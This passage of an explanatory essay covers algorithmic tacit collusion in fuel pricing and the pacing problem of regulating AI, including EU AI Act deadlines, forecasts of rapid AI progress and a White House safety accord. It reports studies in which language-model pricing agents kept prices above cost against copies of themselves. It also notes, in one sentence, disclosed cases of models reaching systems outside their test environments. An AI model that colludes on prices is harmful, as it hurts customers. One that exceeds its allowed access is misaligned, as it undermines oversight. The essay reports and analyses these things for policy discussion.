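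In Ohlhausen's example, the law lets three gas stations copy one another's prices because such arrangements often collapse. A hypothetical example helps explain how software can keep one going. Suppose each station sells 100 gallons an hour and earns 20 cents a gallon, or $20 an hour. If one owner cuts her price by four cents and doubles her sales, she earns $32 an hour until the others match her. Then each station sells 100 gallons an hour again but earns only 16 cents a gallon, or $16 an hour.

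| Time before rivals match the cut | Extra profit first | Time until the lower price has wiped it out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $144 | 36 hours |
| 5 minutes | $1 | 15 minutes |

A price cut, which benefits drivers, is tempting when rivals are slow to respond but hardly worthwhile when they are fast. The owner with binoculars in Ohlhausen's example does exactly what he did before, only sooner, but that speed removes his rivals' reason to undercut him.

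Since 2013 German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time, so that drivers can find the cheapest petrol. The authorities introduced the rule partly because they were worried about tacit collusion, but stations' pricing software can use the same data to monitor rivals' prices.

### Language models as price setters

The early simulations were doubtful because they required long training, but this may be less of a problem for language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes these models as plausible price setters because they do not need this long training and can work in many markets from written instructions.

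Whether language models keep prices high depends on how a firm uses them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a market where customers always buy from the cheapest seller. Collusion should be hard in such a market, and most of the older learning programs tested there did end up charging close to cost, though some needed millions of periods. Language models that saw the full history of prices, including their rivals', and set a new price every period kept prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Models that saw only a summary of their own results and set a range of prices for many periods at once moved towards competitive prices.

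This is encouraging because a small change in design could protect customers. But the firm chooses the design, and an investigator who examined only the model and its instructions could miss the design's effect. In some mixed markets, one model kept returning to a high price while the other charged a little less, and both prices stayed above cost.

Leniency programmes, which Ohlhausen relied on to expose secret cartels, are little help here because no employee has an agreement to confess. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, add that coordination is hard to attribute to a particular agent and a developer can replace a punished agent with a slightly altered copy.

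### New laws and the remaining gap

Fortune reports that the governors of California and New York signed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and that cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have passed their own. New York's law covers landlords whose software uses data from several owners. California's applies to every industry. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and coercing others into following the algorithm's recommendations. It also makes it easier for competition lawsuits to survive an early motion to dismiss.

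These laws mostly strengthen the rules against arrangements like RealPage's. They would do little about two petrol stations that separately buy different pricing programs, each of which learns from prices on a public website.

Ohlhausen's argument that there is no sensible remedy for such conduct is weaker when software sets the prices. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and agencies could demand a firm's program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs of concern before firms use them and flagging any that punish price cuts. A regulator could also make software wait a day before matching a rival's cut. This would restore the reward for undercutting in the desert town, although some drivers would wait longer for cheaper petrol.

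Such rules would have drawbacks, and one study of German petrol stations is not enough to justify them for every market. A program that matches a lower price is often doing what competition law is meant to encourage. But the evidence is strong enough to undermine the reason for exempting tacit collusion. Calvano and colleagues note that competition authorities are lenient towards it partly because they think people find it extremely difficult. The exemption was tolerable while owners were slow to react, lost patience or undercut one another. If software does none of these things, the exemption will permit far more harm than people expected when they accepted it, and hiring more investigators won't help, because the conduct is legal.

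## When the technology changes faster than rules can be made

Existing law permits the kind of pricing software that may be raising German petrol prices, so only a new rule could stop it. Making and revising rules is usually the slowest part of governance. Car parks change far more slowly than AI, yet Britain's framework for private car parks was still unfinished seven years after Parliament passed an Act.

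The legal scholar Gary Marchant and two co-editors devoted a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, to what they called the pacing problem. According to Marchant, the problem arises because laws often assume that a technology will not change, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adapt. The American trading halts of 1988, which regulators set in points instead of percentages, are an example of the first cause.

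### Measuring the lag

The pacing problem is a claim about two rates, so in principle it is possible to test it:

relative lag = time needed to make an enforceable rule / time until the technology outdates it

If a rule takes longer to make than the technology takes to change, the rule is out of date before anyone can enforce it. A rule that takes three years to make is useless for a technology that changes fundamentally every two years, though it is fine for one that does so every ten.

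How long regulation lags behind a technology depends heavily on which dates are compared. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority had used an existing privacy law to order a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data. The European Union's duties for developers of such general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and enforcement began a year after that. The lag was therefore four months for concerns about personal data and nearly four years for concerns about the models themselves.

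Judging when a rule becomes outdated is even harder. A duty to label AI-generated pictures still makes sense as the pictures improve, but a rule that contains a number can become outdated quickly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but it lets the European Commission change that number without a new law. Legislators can therefore shorten the lag by drafting rules differently. Measuring the lag only for technologies that had caused trouble would also exaggerate how common long lags are.

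### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for anyone who wants to act sooner. People can easily change a technology early on, when they don't know what it will do, but by the time they know, changing it has become expensive. His example was a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

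Speed makes the dilemma worse even if people also learn faster. Suppose a technology's effects become clear after five years, and after fifteen it is too entrenched to change. Legislators then have ten years to act. If both happen ten times faster, legislators have one year, but passing a bill still takes as long as before.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct later, advice that can apply to AI too. If a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can withdraw it in an afternoon, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

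### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could leave institutions far less time to respond than they are used to. They note that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total.

MacAskill and Moorhouse trace this partly to how companies train models. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements after the main training are worth perhaps another threefold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 40-fold a year, which they put at "more than 30x".

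Such growth hardly matters while AI does little research, but it soon matters a lot. Suppose people do 100 units of research a year and AI does one, and that people's output grows by 5% a year while AI's grows tenfold each year. Two years later, people do about 110 units and AI does 100, and a year after that AI does 1,000.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that once AI can stand in for human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect this even if AI doesn't speed up its own development, companies stop adding computing power, and algorithms improve more slowly.

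The weakest step in the argument is the one from research effort to progress. Ten times as many researchers don't make ten times as many discoveries if they are all waiting for the same experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics and computer science. Regulators might therefore face new software long before new medicines.

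Speeding up events tenfold could change their outcome, because people can't think or negotiate ten times faster. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

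Institutions also have fixed schedules that faster computers wouldn't shorten. The US drug regulator must give 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings. It held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the notice rule partly caused the delay.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some hard questions can wait until AI can help answer them, but not those about dangers that arrive before AI is both capable and trustworthy. Waiting also won't work where the chance to act disappears early. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows which will lead in AI, but once one is ahead, it would have little reason to agree. Early decisions about who owns resources in space, or what rights AI systems should have, could set precedents that are hard to reverse. Slow institutions take years to reform, so a government that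 starts once the change is under way may finish too late.

### A forecast for 2027

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote about the coming decade, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects much of this sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would rather have on its own than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

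The forecasters' main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, the forecasters concluded that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution.

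They then extended the trend in several ways. A simple extrapolation gave July or September 2027, one based on how much staff said AI helped them gave mid-2028, and a fuller model gave February 2027. Several of these results depend on data about one company, so they are less independent than they look. METR's public report also omits the specific evidence for its view that growth in computing power doesn't explain the faster progress, so outsiders can't check that step.

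The group's forecasting record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's best-known scenario, a figure later raised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the group's dates, and even its fastest model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up the group inferred in November. Such a large revision after one report is a reason to distrust the group's precise dates, including the later ones it has just abandoned.

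Lifland and colleagues want a pause or slowdown in the industry, followed by an international agreement. That would address the pacing problem by giving rule-makers more time instead of asking them to work faster.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against these expectations in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish three steps: inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to use it. They argue that society changes at the speed of adoption, which depends on habits, training, budgets and law.

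Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be especially slow, often rightly, where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in a hospital system.

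If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions have time to learn from early uses and correct their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning the ability to absorb many kinds of shock, over drastic restrictions based on one forecast.

In a guide published in September 2025, they replied to critics that "normal" did not mean trivial or harmless, since electricity was a normal technology too. They also argued that headlines about rapid adoption confuse trying a product with relying on it. Almost a year after ChatGPT introduced slower but more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day.

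In November 2025, they and several AI Futures Project forecasters published a list of points they agreed on. Two of these were that AI is a normal technology for now, and that AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be one if companies built and deployed it soon. Much of the remaining dispute is about how soon that could happen.

Slow adoption is good protection against AI that can do harm only after an organisation adopts it. For example, a regulator can set conditions before a hospital lets software make diagnoses. But slow adoption protects much less against what other people do with AI. The number of self-represented lawsuits in American courts nearly doubled without the courts having to reorganise anything, because the plaintiffs only needed a chatbot. AI companies can also use their own models without a hospital's caution, so progress inside them could speed up while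 most of the economy changed slowly.

### When waiting pays

Even legislators who fear a new technology may do better to wait. Postponing a decision that is hard to reverse has what economists call option value if the delay will bring useful information. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some use of AI is harmful, and legislators will know in two years whether it is. If a needless rule would cost €1 billion before it was repealed, the expected cost of legislating now is 70% of that, or €700 million.

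If the harm is real, it costs €100 million in the first year and doubles every year. When a rule can take effect at once, waiting two years allows €300 million of extra harm. There is only a 30% chance that the harm is real, so the expected cost of waiting is €90 million, and legislators should wait.

Now suppose that any rule takes four years to make. Legislators who start immediately can stop the harm after year four, while those who wait two years can stop it only after year six. The harm in years five and six comes to €4.8 billion, which gives waiting an expected cost of €1.44 billion, so legislators should start now. They could also drop the bill after two years if the harm turned out not to exist, which further lowers the cost of starting early.

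Waiting is therefore most attractive to a government that can act quickly when it needs to. The same reasoning can favour delaying the technology if its effects would be harder to undo than a law.

AI might help governments act faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for advice and negotiation, and removing rules that make it needlessly difficult for officials to use AI. The gain depends on how much of the work AI can take over:

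new total = time for human steps + time for other work / speed-up

If a rule takes 12 months to research and draft and another 24 for consultation, negotiation and votes, then researching and drafting ten times faster reduces the total from 36 months to about 25. Even instant research and drafting would leave 24. Governments could also shorten the consultation, but the people they consulted would have less time to find mistakes.

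AI could speed up enforcement more than rulemaking, because applying a rule, as a spam filter does, doesn't require a new vote each time. AI could also inspect records that officials have no time to read. But enforcing an outdated rule faster may only produce mistakes sooner, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with an unlawful method of calculating debts, so faster enforcement doesn't replace revising the rules.

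### The AI Act's moving deadlines

The EU has tried to legislate for AI in advance, and has since had to revise its own timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the final Act |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes delaying the rules for high-risk AI |
| 27 July 2026 | The delay becomes law |
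| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of many other rules begins |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most listed high-risk uses are due to apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products are due to apply |

Companies that use AI in recruitment, for example, will have had more than six and a half years between the proposal and the start of their main duties. Some of that time was useful, because ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still debating the proposal, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models before passing it.

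The delay became law six days before the original deadline for most high-risk uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, explains that European standards bodies missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025, for writing technical standards that companies could follow to show that they complied. The first standard was not ready until October 2026, more than three years after the Commission asked for them. The delay fits Marchant's complaint about slow institutions better than his complaint about static laws, since the technology hadn't made the duties obsolete.

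In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) objects that the EU merely bought itself time. She thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic. If organisations adopt AI slowly, a sixteen-month delay may do little damage and could lead to better standards. But if the AI Futures Project is right that 2027 will be the most important year, the duties for most listed uses will begin only in its last month.

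The EU can also move faster. The Commission's proposal to amend the Act became law in just over eight months, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The same amendment banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, less than 13 months after the Commission's proposal. It probably helped that the harm was easy to describe and hardly anyone would defend it.

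### The White House accord

The American government chose a quicker route, in keeping with its March framework. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should control the risks of their most advanced models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and have an independent board committee make sure any problems are fixed.

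The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

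The accord was a fast response to events. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which their models reached systems outside their test environments, and the accord specifically covers unintended access. Its first deadlines fall about three months after the signing. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of making them law. If Congress did so, it could draw on some experience of which controls work, unlike the EU when it wrote its Act.

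But it is easier to make rules quickly when nobody has to obey them. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The minimum standards are internal, so a company could meet the January deadline with weak standards.

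Private rules can work without a statute. Gmail's rules for bulk senders do, because Gmail can refuse mail from anyone who breaks them. The accord gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a model's release. Existing law might add a little force, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception. But where a company has promised only to "aim" to hold a meeting, the commission would struggle to prove that it broke the promise.

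The signatories and officials don't agree on what they have achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. So far, Amodei's description is more accurate. The government and companies quickly named a problem and agreed on who should look for it, but they have not yet decided what happens when someone finds it.

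Meeting the December and January deadlines would be weak evidence that the accord works, since a company can hire an auditor and ignore the advice. A company delaying a model to fix a serious fault found by an auditor would be much stronger evidence. But under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, so the public might never learn of the fault or the delay.
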